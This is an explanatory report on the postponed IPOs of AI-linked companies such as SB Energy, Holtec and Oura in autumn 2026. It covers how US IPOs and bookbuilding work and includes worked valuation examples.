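# AI-related IPOs postponed in autumn 2026

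## What Semafor reported, and how an IPO works

In autumn 2026, several companies that build, power or supply data centers for artificial intelligence postponed their initial public offerings (IPOs). In an IPO, a privately owned company sells shares to the public for the first time, and the shares then trade on an exchange. The postponements came in a record year for US IPOs, and in November Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, completed the largest IPO ever.

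The news site Semafor reported two of the postponements on 22 September, in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026). SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank that develops data centers and power plants, and Holtec, a nuclear company from Camden, New Jersey, had both put off their IPOs after investors balked. Meanwhile, SoftBank seemed to find plenty of buyers for the junk bonds (bonds that pay high interest because default is more likely) it was selling to fund its investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Goswami concluded from this contrast that the "first-order AI trades", meaning the investments closest to AI itself, were holding up, while "a fragility" was emerging "further down the chain among smaller deals".

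The news about the two companies came from a New York Times report published a day earlier. 卜 summarized that report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑*. SB Energy had planned to finish its IPO in September. Investors doubted the target valuation of $50 billion or more, and the banks could not find enough buyers within the price range set by the company and its advisers. The IPO was postponed to the middle or end of October. Holtec had shelved its IPO the week before.

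The Times tied both cases to public hostility towards data centers, and Investing.com relayed the story under the headline *Data center companies delay IPOs amid growing public opposition*. Goswami instead points to the size of the deals and their place in the supply chain. Both explanations may be true, but they imply different outcomes. If opposition to construction is the cause, AI companies that need no new buildings should list easily whatever their size. Small suppliers should struggle even without public opposition if the cause is size and place in the supply chain.

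Two postponements are weak evidence for either view. On 14 October, the Chinese business site 虎嗅 reported in *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (2026) that at least four companies had postponed or withdrawn their IPOs within a month: Holtec, the smart ring maker Oura, the Australian data center company Firmus, and the data center operator AirTrunk. SB Energy was not among those four, so the total is at least five. Oura fits this group only loosely because about 80% of its revenue comes from selling hardware to consumers.

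### From confidential filing to first trading day

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, oversees IPOs. According to the SEC's *Going Public*, a company must file a registration statement before it offers shares to the public, and it may not sell any until SEC staff declare that statement "effective". Most US companies use Form S-1 as their registration statement. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which gives buyers information about the company's business, finances and risks.

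Latham & Watkins' *US IPO Guide* puts the closing of the sale about 120 to 180 days after a company decides to go ahead with an IPO. But Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026) cites members of an SEC advisory committee as saying that companies typically prepare for six to 12 months before investors give them any feedback on valuation. A company therefore does most of the work, and pays for it, before it learns how investors value it, which is one reason IPOs tend to fail late.

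The company usually begins with a confidential draft. Most companies used to have to make their draft public while SEC staff were still reviewing it. Critics said this long exposure, and the stigma of failing to complete an IPO, kept companies away from public markets, according to JD Supra's *SEC Commences Expanded Nonpublic Review*. The 2012 JOBS Act led the SEC to accept confidential drafts from "emerging growth companies", a category for smaller issuers. SEC staff extended the option to all IPO issuers in 2017 and widened it again in 2025 (Fried Frank, 2025). SB Energy announced on 20 May 2026 that it had filed confidentially, as The Manila Times reported in *SoftBank-backed SB Energy confidentially files for US IPO* (2026).

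SEC lawyers and accountants who know the industry then read the draft. The SEC says their comments may ask the company to explain something, revise its disclosure or disclose more. The company responds and amends the draft, often over several rounds, and the letters generally become public after the review ends. The staff check disclosure but do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, so a company can pass the review and still find no buyers.

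Next the company files its registration statement publicly. SB Energy did so on 1 September, 104 days after announcing its confidential draft, and sought up to $5 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *SoftBank-backed power infrastructure developer SB Energy files for an estimated $5 billion* (2026). A company must then wait 15 days before marketing the shares, so SB Energy could start on 16 September at the earliest.

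The wait gives investors time to read but exposes the company to market changes in the meantime. Goodwin's *Edwin O'Connor Participates in SEC's Small Business Capital Formation Advisory Committee Meeting* reports that O'Connor, a capital markets lawyer at the firm, asked the committee in April 2026 to shorten or abolish the wait so that companies could go public when market conditions were favorable.

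After the wait, executives and the underwriters (the banks that manage the sale) hold a roadshow, a week or two of meetings in which they present the company to fund managers. The company amends its prospectus to add a price range, and the banks collect orders from investors, a process called bookbuilding. Oura opened its roadshow on 21 September and planned to set its price on the 29th.

The last steps of an IPO happen quickly. SEC staff can declare a registration statement effective before it includes a price. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Updates Its Guidance To Enable IPO Registration Statements To Go Effective During Government Shutdown* explains that Rule 430A lets a company leave out the price and everything that depends on it. The company and its banks can therefore wait for the final orders before setting the price, usually in the evening. Trading normally opens the next morning. Investors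 pay and receive their shares within days, and the banks deduct their commission from the proceeds.

### Where a company can stop, and what it loses

A company may stop at any point until it sells its first share. Stopping costs more the longer it waits.

A company that postpones its IPO during the confidential review mainly loses the fees it paid to lawyers and auditors and the time its managers spent on the filing. If it has not announced its plans, few outsiders will ever know about the postponement. SB Energy gave up some of that privacy when it announced its confidential filing in May.

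Once the registration statement is public, competitors, customers and journalists can read the company's accounts and the risks it lists, whether or not the IPO happens. SB Energy and Holtec both stopped after this point. Holtec filed publicly on 10 July and postponed about ten weeks later. The stated reason was market conditions, and the chief executive added that worries about the AI sector had played a part, according to World Nuclear News in *Holtec postpones planned stock market launch* (2026).

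Stopping during the roadshow does more damage to a company's reputation, because investors will assume that orders fell short or that the company refused the price on offer. But going ahead can be worse. In February 2026 the Wall Street broker Clear Street cut both its price range and the amount it wanted to raise, then delayed its IPO, and gave it up a week later. Bhandari's Reuters report quoted Kat Liu of the research firm IPOX as saying that a weakly received deal "would have risked the stigma of a 'failed' IPO". If a company's shares sink on the first day, it has a low public price for as long as they stay down, whereas a company that stays private may still get a better price later.

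A company that stops its IPO in the short period after its registration statement takes effect but before the first sale also faces a legal burden. It must file regular reports like any listed company, even if it has sold nothing. Securities Law Blog's *Terminating Reporting Obligations In An Abandoned IPO* (2024) describes how to end this duty. The company withdraws the registration statement with the SEC's consent and then files a form to end its reporting duties, provided that the separate registration needed for an exchange listing has not yet taken effect. After the first sale, the company can no longer withdraw the registration statement and can only remove the unsold shares from registration, according to SEC staff answers in PwC's *Section 249 Rule 477*.

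For a company with large building plans, though, the biggest loss from postponing an IPO may be the money it expected to raise. SB Energy had counted on the proceeds to keep building its Ohio data center.

### Postponed and withdrawn

Newspapers use "delay", "shelve" and "pull" almost interchangeably, but there is a legal difference. A company can postpone its IPO without anyone's permission, and it usually leaves the registration statement on file. When the market improves, it can update its accounts, amend the prospectus, set a new price range and resume the IPO. If only a few weeks have passed, little of the earlier work is lost.

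A company withdraws its IPO filing under SEC Rule 477. The rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires a signed application that fully explains the reasons and confirms that the company has sold no securities. If the company applies before the registration statement takes effect, the withdrawal is automatic unless the SEC objects within 15 days. The SEC does not refund the filing fee, and it keeps both the registration statement and the withdrawal request in its public files.

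To try again, the company must file a new registration statement. It can put the old filing fee toward the new one and, according to PwC's collection, refer to exhibits from the withdrawn filing. It can also raise money from private investors. The SEC wrote its rules on withdrawal partly to let companies switch between public and private fundraising as markets change, so a withdrawal may mean either that a company has found money elsewhere or that it has found none.

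Clear Street postponed its IPO, then withdrew it within a week. SB Energy and Holtec had only postponed theirs when Semafor wrote about them, although one account described Holtec's as shelved indefinitely. SB Energy's date then slipped again. The Chinese financial site 金融界 relayed a report of 22 October that the company was considering December or 2027 (*手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷*, 2026). Firmus withdrew its IPO on 9 October. AirTrunk paused its plan to list a property trust in Singapore, which fell under that market's rules rather than the SEC's.

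### The AI supply chain

"Further down the chain" can mean several things, so it helps to follow the payments. People and businesses pay for AI services, and the money passes through a series of contracts to the companies that generate electricity.

| Link in the chain | What it sells | Who pays it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Access to AI models | Consumers and businesses | OpenAI, Anthropic |
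| Chipmakers | AI chips | Mainly cloud companies | Nvidia |
| Large cloud companies ("hyperscalers") | Computing power and their own AI services | Model developers and other businesses | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
| AI cloud companies ("neoclouds") | Computing power on AI chips, for rent | Model developers and large cloud companies | CoreWeave, Nscale |
| Data center developers | Powered buildings on long leases | Cloud companies and model developers | SB Energy, DayOne |
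| Power suppliers | Electricity, generators, reactors | Data center operators and utilities | Holtec, Aggreko |

The order shows how closely investors link each business to AI, and it only partly matches the order in which the companies pay each other. Chipmakers rank near the top, although their money comes from the cloud companies below them. They sell a finished product that every AI system needs, and buyers pay for it quickly. A data center developer spends heavily first and collects rent over many years. A reactor company is even further down the chain, because someone has to build a data center, find a tenant and choose nuclear power before it gets an order. In this sense, a company is further down the chain when its earnings depend on more of other people's plans working out.

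Real projects are less orderly than this chain. OpenAI is to rent SB Energy's Ohio site, so a model developer should be paying a data center developer. But SB Energy also receives support from the top of the chain. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia has agreed to buy SB Energy shares in the IPO and to cover part of the loss if the site proves to be worth less than an agreed amount. OpenAI also holds warrants, which are rights to buy SB Energy stock. An investor who declines SB Energy's shares may therefore doubt that OpenAI, at the top of the chain, can pay its rent.

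The two postponed IPOs, SB Energy's and Holtec's, are better described by their distance from AI than by Goswami's word "smaller." They were small compared with Anthropic's, but they were the largest in their own part of the market. Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026) featured seven industrial and utility companies that had filed for IPOs. SB Energy's IPO was the largest at $5 billion, and Holtec's was second at an estimated $2 billion. The smallest, by the construction firm CoVolt Power, sought about $200 million.

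### Why autumn 2026 looked busy

Banks had been preparing for a run of data center IPOs since the spring. In May, Bloomberg Law reported in *Wall Street Readies Data Center IPOs as AI-Linked Debuts Surge* (2026) that a Blackstone vehicle for buying data centers and the Singapore operator DayOne might together raise close to $7 billion. Another operator, Csquare, had filed confidentially, and half a dozen more were considering it. Bankers expected the activity to last 18 months.

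They had good reason. The SEC (2026) counted 208 IPOs in the first half of the year, which raised over $137 billion, compared with 180 that raised over $27 billion in the same months of 2025. Much of the increase came from SpaceX, the rocket and AI group, which went public in June. By early September, Renaissance Capital put the year's total at $146 billion, or $71 billion without SpaceX.

Investors had also looked along the supply chain for the next companies to benefit. 冯 (2026), in *AI基建潮引爆美股能源IPO，复盘上半年募资金额创纪录的背后*, quoted a Royal Bank of Canada analyst who said people first bought companies such as Nvidia, then realized that every chip needs power. Energy shares were also cheaper, at about 18 times annual profits compared with 40 times for information technology. Energy companies raised $12.6 billion in US IPOs in the first half, the most in any half-year since the end of 1999.

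On 8 September Renaissance Capital forecast that 40 to 70 more sizable IPOs could raise over $125 billion by the end of the year. It named Anthropic and the data center company Switch as likely candidates for the fourth quarter, and OpenAI as a possible one. The firm said the forecast depended on the timing of a few enormous deals. SB Energy and Holtec together accounted for about $7 billion, less than 6% of that total, so their postponement could damage confidence in the forecast without reducing the total much.

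Data center companies were nonetheless expected to make up about a third of new share issues for the rest of 2026, according to Semafor, which cited the Times and its unnamed sources. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Renaissance Capital's figures. A third of $125 billion is more than $40 billion, eight times what SB Energy was seeking. A third of the number of deals would be between 13 and 23 companies, far more than Bloomberg Law listed in May. Perhaps the sources left Anthropic out of the total, which would make a third much easier to reach. The figure is best read as a sign of how much bankers relied on data centers, not as a measurement.

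Some of the warnings came before the forecast. SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in June, and by the end of July they had fallen to $108. 金融界, in *AI独角兽IPO盛宴按下暂停键！OpenAI据称推迟上市至2027年，SpaceX暴跌成最刺眼警示* (2026), reported at the start of August that OpenAI was leaning towards going public in 2027. Its advisers feared that small investors had lost enthusiasm, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. An investor who spoke to ION Analytics in July worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would offer more shares than buyers could absorb.

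Suppliers were already in trouble at least two months before Semafor reported it. Renaissance Capital reported that two companies went public in the same week of July and both did poorly. Csquare sold its shares below the planned range, and they still fell 2%. Standard Nuclear, a young maker of reactor fuel, cut its offering by more than half, and its shares then fell 18%. Each had its own problems, since Csquare carried heavy debt and investors were losing interest in speculative companies like Standard Nuclear. But the weakness extended beyond these two deals. 冯 cited Dealogic data showing that nearly two thirds of the energy companies that had gone public in 2025 and 2026 were trading below their IPO price, compared with under 40% of new listings across all industries. This is better evidence for Goswami's claim than the two September postponements are.

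On 25 September, Reuters reported in *Data centre IPO hopefuls brave tougher market as investor scrutiny grows* (2026) that DayOne was still preparing to go public as early as November, though higher interest rates and other companies' setbacks could make a listing harder.

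## How investors' orders set a price, and why Oura stopped on pricing day

In bookbuilding, banks use orders from fund managers to find out what investors will pay for a company that has no market price yet. No formula turns the orders into a price, so the banks and the company agree on the price. The orders are not binding, and a fund can enlarge, shrink or cancel its order until the book closes.

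In *Bookbuilding* (2002), Cornelli and Goldreich examined the complete order books of 63 share issues, including 37 IPOs, that a large European bank ran between 1995 and 1999. The books contained three kinds of order. A strike bid asks for a number of shares, or for shares worth a set amount of money, whatever the final price. A limit bid adds a maximum price. A step bid combines several limits, so a fund might ask for two million shares at $20 but only one million at $22. The bank adds up all the orders to form a demand curve, which shows how many shares investors want at each price.

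### A worked example

Suppose a company offers 100 million shares at $20 to $24 each. Funds order 40 million shares at $24. Others will pay up to $22, which brings total orders at that price to 70 million shares. A third group will pay only $20, which brings total orders at $20 to 130 million.

| Price | Shares ordered at this price or higher | Orders divided by shares offered | Most the sale could raise |
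|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | 40 million | 0.4 | $0.96 billion |
| $22 | 70 million | 0.7 | $1.54 billion |
| $20 | 130 million | 1.3 | $2 billion |

The bank cannot sell all the shares at $24 or $22. At $20 it has more orders than shares, so the whole issue sells and raises $2 billion. If the bank cuts every order by the same proportion, each fund receives about 77% of the shares it asked for.

Now suppose the shares belong to an existing owner who will not sell for less than $22, a minimum economists call a reservation price. The order book is the same, but at $22 it is 30 million shares short. The owner could sell 70 million shares and keep the rest, but that would leave fewer shares to trade and show investors that demand was weak. If the owner postpones the IPO instead, newspapers can still accurately report that it was 1.3 times oversubscribed, because that figure includes orders below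 $22.

### Why "oversubscribed" can mislead

The oversubscription ratio is the number of shares ordered divided by the number on offer. It depends on the price at which the bank counts orders, so the book in the example is oversubscribed at $20 but undersubscribed at $22. A report that gives the ratio without the price omits the information that matters most to a seller.

Funds also ask for more shares than they want. A fund that wants a million shares but expects to receive half its order has good reason to ask for two million. If all the funds in the example had doubled their orders, real demand at $20 would be 65 million shares, but the bank would still sell 100 million. The funds would probably sell the 35 million shares they didn't want on the first day. Banks know that funds pad their orders, but they have to guess by how much.

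High oversubscription ratios are therefore common. In Cornelli and Goldreich's sample, the average IPO was 9.1 times oversubscribed at its final price, and one reached 62 times. The ratio was also a poor guide to that price, explaining on its own 37.5% of the variation in where the bank set it relative to the range. The average limit price explained 81.5%, although only 17.5% of bids carried a limit. Most funds had asked for shares at any price, and the bank learned more from the minority that named one. The sample is old and comes from a single bank, but Cornelli and Goldreich found that bank's practice similar to that of large US banks.

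The same order books help explain why companies call off an IPO so late. On average, 56% of demand arrived in the last three days before the book closed. A company that seems short of orders a week into its roadshow may still fill the book, so it has reason to wait until the end to decide.

### Why funds reveal what they would pay

A fund that thinks the shares are worth $24 has a motive to hide it, because the bank would raise the price if it knew, and the fund's profit would disappear. Benveniste and Spindt (1989), in *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues*, modeled bookbuilding as an auction that solves this problem by rewarding investors for honesty. The bank sets the price somewhat below what the shares are worth and gives more shares to the investors whose orders revealed strong demand.

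The model predicts that new issues will rise on their first day of trading, which economists call underpricing, and that banks will favor their regular investors. In Cornelli and Goldreich's description of the theory, regular investors also provide a form of insurance, because they buy shares in unpopular issues as well as popular ones. A company whose IPO draws few of these investors has less protection when demand is weak.

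The evidence mostly fits. *The underpricing of initial public offerings and the partial adjustment phenomenon* (Hanley, 1993) found that US issues priced above their range rose more on average than all others, as expected if banks respond to strong orders by raising the price only part of the way and leave the rest as a reward for investors. In the European order books, the bank favored the bids that had moved the price most when it handed out shares. IPOs in that sample gained 7.6% on their first day.

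Underpricing costs the seller money. In the worked example, each dollar off the price moves $100 million from the seller to the funds.

### The option to walk away

The seller's main defense is the right to call off the IPO. Busaba, Benveniste and Guo (2001), in *The option to withdraw IPOs during the premarket*, proposed that this right strengthens the seller's bargaining position even when the seller never uses it. A fund that bids too low risks getting no shares. If funds believe that the owner in the example will refuse to sell below $22, those that value the shares at $22 or more have less reason to understate their valuations.

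Busaba and colleagues found that underpricing was lower when investors thought a withdrawal more likely. Companies that withdrew their IPOs were no smaller or less profitable than those that completed them, and their banks had equally good reputations, so a cancelled IPO isn't proof of a bad company. Withdrawal was related to a company's debt, its revenues, its plans for the money, the expected size of the issue and whether venture capital funds had backed it. It was also related to Nasdaq returns and the number of other IPOs. According to a library catalogue, the study's data are from 1990 to 1992, so the sizes of these effects may have changed.

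How hard a company should hold out for a higher price depends on what it would lose if the deal failed. *Issuer surplus and the partial adjustment of IPO prices to public information* (Edelen and Kadlec, 2005) models a company that weighs the extra money from a higher price against the chance that the deal fails. As an invented example, suppose the deal has a 90% chance of success at $20 a share and a 50% chance at $22.

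- An owner who values the shares at $16 if the company stays private expects to gain 0.9 × $4 = $3.60 a share at the lower price and 0.5 × $6 = $3.00 at the higher one. This owner should choose $20.
- An owner who values them at $18 expects to gain 0.9 × $2 = $1.80 at the lower price and 0.5 × $4 = $2.00 at the higher one. This owner should choose $22 and accept an even chance of failure.

In the model, the gain from going public depends on the share prices of similar listed companies. If those prices rise while a company waits to sell, it has more to gain from going public and more to lose if the deal fails, so it raises its own price by only part of the increase. By the same logic, when those prices fall, the company has less to lose, so it has less reason to accept a low offer and its IPO is more likely to fail. Data center companies were in that position in autumn 2026, when shares in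 listed AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave were falling.

Market news seems to affect an IPO's price mainly through investors' orders. Cornelli and Goldreich found that investors changed their bids in response to public information, and that the bank relied on those changes rather than the news when setting the price. So if a company blames "the market" and a banker blames low bids, they may be describing the same problem.

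Sometimes a bank raises the price to keep a reluctant seller from withdrawing. Busaba, Liu and Restrepo (2019), in *Do Underwriters Price Up IPOs to Prevent Withdrawal?*, studied IPOs with weak demand that sold at exactly the bottom of their price range. They reasoned that when the risk of withdrawal had been high, the bank had probably raised the price to the seller's minimum. After trading began, those shares returned 8.4 percentage points less, or about $3.40 on a $40 share, than shares in other weakly demanded IPOs where the seller's minimum had probably not affected the price. Investors who suspect that a bank has raised the price this way therefore have good reason not to buy.

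### How often companies withdraw, and how they fare afterwards

Companies withdraw about 30% of the IPOs they file in the United States, compared with 12% in Europe, according to a 2019 estimate cited in *Sell Or Die*, a study of what happens to firms after they withdraw. A few withdrawn or postponed deals in one autumn are therefore not, by themselves, a sign of crisis.

Most companies that withdraw an IPO do not come back. *Sell Or Die* cites three earlier studies that found this, but notes that some companies withdraw because they have found a better option, such as a buyer. One of the three, Dunbar and Foerster's *Second time lucky?* (2008), examined the companies that did return and complete an IPO. Venture capital backing and a reputable lead bank were key predictors of a successful return. The study also found that the possibility of returning affected the decision to withdraw, which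 makes sense because a company that expects a second chance gives up less by withdrawing.

Lian and Wang (2009), in *Does the Market Incorporate Previous IPO Withdrawals When Pricing Second‐Time IPOs?*, compared companies that returned after withdrawing an IPO with similar companies that went public at the same time on their first attempt. The returning companies sold their shares at a significant discount, which changing banks reduced but did not remove. Over the long run, their shares did about as well as those of the matched companies, so investors may have paid less for them because of the earlier failure itself.

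All this research concerns companies that formally withdrew. A company that postpones for a few weeks and leaves its filing in place, as Oura did, has given up less and is probably more likely to return than the studies suggest.

### Oura's offer

Oura, founded in Finland in 2013, makes a ring that tracks sleep, activity and heart health. It filed publicly for an IPO on 3 September 2026 and offered 50 million shares at $40 to $44, which would have raised up to $2.2 billion.

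Press reports gave several valuations for the same offer because they counted different shares or used different prices. Dina (2026) explains in *'Oura will not receive any proceeds'* that Oura's roughly 320 million common shares were worth about $14.1 billion at the top of the price range. Adding stock options and shares promised to employees, which gives the "fully diluted" count, raised the valuation to about $15.7 billion. Reuters' *Oura targets US$15.62 billion valuation in U.S. IPO* (2026) used the fully diluted count. The $13.5 billion figure that also circulated is the value of the common shares at the $42 midpoint.

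A month earlier, in August, Lipschultz and Gurman (2026) reported in *Smart Ring Maker Oura Seeks Up to $3B in IPO* that the company and its backers wanted to raise as much as $3 billion at a valuation above $16 billion. By the start of the roadshow, the maximum sum had fallen by about a quarter while the valuation had barely moved, so Oura had mostly cut the number of shares rather than the price.

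Oura's revenue rose to $1.21 billion in the nine months to June, from $697.6 million a year earlier, and its net income rose to $60.8 million from $1.6 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Smart ring maker Oura files for IPO as revenue jumps 74%* (2026). Oura had 5.7 million paying members and expected revenue to rise 90% for the full financial year.

The same accounts also show a net loss "attributable to stockholders" of $924.3 million, according to *Smart Ring Maker Oura Files for US IPO as Revenue Surges* (Patnaik, 2026). The two results differ by about $985 million, probably because Oura had been buying back preferred stock from early investors, who sold $1.09 billion of it. When a company pays more for preferred shares than their value in its books, accountants subtract the excess from the profit that belongs to common shareholders. If so, the loss reflects a payout to early backers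 rather than a failing business.

Those backers were also the main sellers in the IPO. Of the 50 million shares, 36.5 million belonged to existing shareholders and 13.5 million to the company. At $44, the shareholders would have collected about $1.61 billion and Oura about $594 million before fees. The banks could sell another 7.5 million shares from existing shareholders if demand was strong.

### What happened on pricing day

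Oura postponed its IPO on 29 September, hours before it was to set the price. It said it did so "despite strong demand" and blamed "uncertainty in the IPO market". Its chief executive, Tom Hale, said the company had "the luxury of choosing our moment".

An IPO can attract strong demand and still be postponed if the orders come at prices the sellers will not accept. Primack (2026), in *Smart-ring maker Oura delays $2 billion IPO*, reported that this happened to Oura. According to an unnamed source close to the deal, orders came to about five times the shares on offer, but this did not mean that investors would pay the top of the range. Oura could not get the price it wanted, partly because swings in bond yields and oil prices had unsettled the market.

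Oura's ratio of five is well below the average of nine in the European sample. The comparison is rough, because the European figures are decades old and include in the supply the extra shares that banks may sell. Calculated the same way, Oura's ratio would be a little over four.

The mix of investors placing orders seems to have been a problem too. KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, a Reuters story of 22 October, cited a person familiar with the matter who said that few long-only investors (funds that buy shares to hold and do not bet on falls) took part. If so, most of the orders probably came from hedge funds and other faster traders, and the share price could have dropped as soon as they sold.

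Oura did not list, so the phrase "Oura's recent IPO" in the Reuters story must refer to the failed attempt. Telecompaper's *Oura postpones share offering amid IPO market uncertainty* noted that the SEC had not declared Oura's registration statement effective when the company stopped, so it could not legally have sold any shares. In mid-October the Chinese site 虎嗅 still counted Oura among the companies that had postponed or withdrawn their IPOs. To list by 22 October, Oura would have had to reopen its order book and finish the sale in about a week, and the Reuters story describes Anthropic as the only technology IPO left on the autumn calendar. Investors had placed orders in September, which is why a source could describe the would-be buyers.

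### Four explanations

*Why Oura really pulled its IPO* (Chittum, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes market specialists, none of whom believed the company's reason. Jay Ritter, who directs an IPO research program at the University of Florida, said that companies always blame market conditions and never admit that their own valuation was unrealistic. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson called the explanation "a little bit of a stretch" because the stock market had been stable. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was up more than 13% for the year and within 1% of its record.

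Luria's argument is weaker than it looks because an index of large listed companies can do well while investors avoid new listings. Associated Press' *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026) reports that Renaissance Capital found the IPO market had slowed in the third quarter. The firm pointed to rising interest rates, higher bond yields and worry about a slowdown in AI spending. "Uncertainty in the IPO market" described conditions fairly, even if it did not explain why Oura in particular postponed its offering.

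Valuation comes closer to an explanation. Chittum cites a Bloomberg report that some prospective buyers stayed out because the target was too high. Oura was asking for nearly ten times its annual sales, annualizing the revenue of its latest nine months. Luria compared it with Peloton and GoPro, two earlier makers of popular gadgets. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, sold its shares at $29 in 2019, and they had since lost over 82%. GoPro, which makes cameras, sold its shares at $24 in 2014, and they had lost over 94%. Fortune also listed competition, including from Apple, among the suspected causes. Competition could explain why funds bid low, but they knew about Apple before the roadshow began, so it does little to explain the timing.

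Yet a high valuation alone does not force a company to stop, because it can lower its price, as Firmus did before it withdrew. Oura could have sold shares well below $40 and still beaten its last private valuation. That valuation, from September 2025, was $11 billion, or roughly $31 to $34 a share based on the share counts in its filing.

The structure of the deal best explains why Oura refused. Primack noted that sales by insiders "put a premium on pricing". Each dollar off the price would have cost the existing shareholders $36.5 million and the company only $13.5 million. A company that needs cash to build something may accept a low price because delay would hurt it more. Oura was profitable and did not need the cash, and some of its early investors had already sold shares, so in Edelen and Kadlec's terms its owners had little to lose if the offering failed.

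Under Busaba, Benveniste and Guo's theory, such a strong position should bring higher bids. Investors had good reason to believe that Oura could wait, but they still did not meet its price. This suggests that many of them really valued the shares at less, though heavy selling by insiders may have been part of the reason, since buyers tend to wonder what the sellers know.

### How far Oura is an AI company

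Oura's link to AI is its app. Renaissance Capital's *Oura Farming* (2026) describes software that turns the ring's readings into AI-generated guidance and more than 50 health measures. Members pay a subscription for the full set, but subscriptions brought in only about a fifth of revenue. Hale has argued that AI will protect Oura from competitors because the company holds 42 billion hours of data from its users. Garfinkle's *OpenAI punted. Anthropic stalled. The hottest imminent IPO fits on your finger* (2026) quoted that claim a week before the postponement but concluded that Oura "won't be an AI IPO".

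Whether investors saw Oura as an AI-enabled health platform or a ring maker affected the price. A vice president at IPOX told Chittum that investors could justify the valuation for a health platform, but that it was "pretty hefty" for a ring maker. The low bids suggest that many funds saw Oura as a ring maker.

Oura's halted IPO therefore provides little evidence for or against Goswami's claim that weakness was spreading down the AI supply chain. Oura neither builds data centers nor sells to them, so public anger at their construction cannot have hurt it. Its failure is better evidence that the market for new shares was hard in general, since Bamboo Insurance also shelved an IPO that September. The postponements and withdrawals relevant to Goswami's claim include those of SB Energy, Holtec, Firmus and AirTrunk, which all depend on data center construction or demand for power.

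## SB Energy and the price of data centers not yet built

Unlike Oura, which was already profitable, SB Energy asked investors to price rent from data centers, most of which were not yet under construction. The company started in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to data centers in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a firm that builds and operates them, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). By June 2026 it had about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and battery projects in California and Texas, but no working data center.

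SB Energy has already leased out three sites. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the registration statement that SB Energy updated on 19 November, lists each site's capacity, measured by how much electricity its computing equipment can draw.

| Site | Tenant | Capacity | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, Travis County, Texas | SoftBank | 0.05 gigawatts | Under construction |
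| Milam County, Texas | OpenAI | 0.75 gigawatts | Under construction |
| PORTS-Pike, Pike County, Ohio | OpenAI | 8.0 gigawatts | Leased, construction not started |

The Ohio site, a former uranium enrichment plant, makes up 91% of the 8.8-gigawatt total. OpenAI signed 17 leases there in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. The first rent should come from the tiny Cosmos site, according to the prospectus cited in Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). SB Energy expects that rent in late 2026.

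OpenAI is the tenant for more than 99% of SB Energy's leased capacity, so anyone who buys the company's shares is betting on OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026) nevertheless quoted Samuel Kerr of the research firm Mergermarket recommending the company as a way to profit from AI's growth without having to pick winners among the large cloud companies.

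### Revenue and losses

SB Energy still earns almost all its revenue from electricity. In the first half of 2026 it took in $138.7 million, up from $83.3 million a year earlier, and lost $3.21 billion. Revenue for the nine months to September was $177.1 million, compared with $164.1 million in the same months of 2025. This implies that third-quarter revenue fell to about $38 million, from about $81 million a year earlier.

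Most of the loss was non-cash. In January, SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants as part of the deal that brought it in as the main tenant in Milam County. The warrants' value rose from $3.6 billion at issue to $5.5 billion at the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. SB Energy's accounts treat the warrants as a liability because the company may have to hand over shares for less than they are worth. When the shares rise in value, the liability grows and the company records the increase as a loss. Excluding the warrants, share-based pay and similar items, it lost $117.3 million in the nine months.

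SB Energy's total loss for the year shrank from $3.21 billion at the end of June to $1.91 billion at the end of September. Unless the two figures count slightly different things, the company must have recorded a gain of roughly $1.3 billion in the third quarter. Much of that gain probably came from a fall in the value of the warrants, which had added about $1.9 billion to the year's losses by the end of June but only $1.2 billion by the end of September. If so, SB Energy lowered its estimate of its shares' value in the same quarter that investors refused to pay the price it asked.

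### What $439 billion of backlog is worth

SB Energy hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion at a valuation of $50 billion or more. Its contracted backlog was $439 billion, nearly nine times that valuation, and $430 billion of it came from data centers. Comparing backlog with valuation can make the shares look cheaper than they are, because backlog is future revenue before costs and includes a dollar due in 2047 at the same value as a dollar due next year.

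To find out what the backlog is worth today, an investor discounts it, which means reducing each future payment according to how long it will take to arrive. The calculation below is an illustration, and every assumption in it is a simplification:

- The tenants pay the full $439 billion in equal yearly amounts over 20 years, or $21.95 billion a year. (A small part of the backlog is really power sales, and some leases may run for a different term.)
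- The first payment arrives at the end of 2028.
- The investor values the payments at the end of 2026 and wants a return of 10% a year, so a dollar due one year later counts as about 91 cents.

The value is then

$21.95 billion × (1 − 1.10⁻²⁰) / 0.10 / 1.10 ≈ $170 billion.

Discounting alone removes about 60% of the backlog, even though every tenant pays in full and on time.

SB Energy estimates that it must spend $176 billion on construction over roughly six years to earn the backlog, excluding servers and chips, which the tenants supply. Because construction takes that long, the full rent cannot start in 2028. In a more realistic version, SB Energy builds one sixth of the capacity each year from 2027 to 2032, and each sixth earns rent for 20 years, starting the year after it is built.

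| Return the investor wants | Value if all rent starts in 2028 | Value if rent starts in six steps | Cost of construction, also discounted | Rent in steps minus construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $238 billion | $206 billion | $144 billion | $62 billion |
| 8% | $200 billion | $166 billion | $136 billion | $30 billion |
| 10% | $170 billion | $136 billion | $128 billion | $8 billion |
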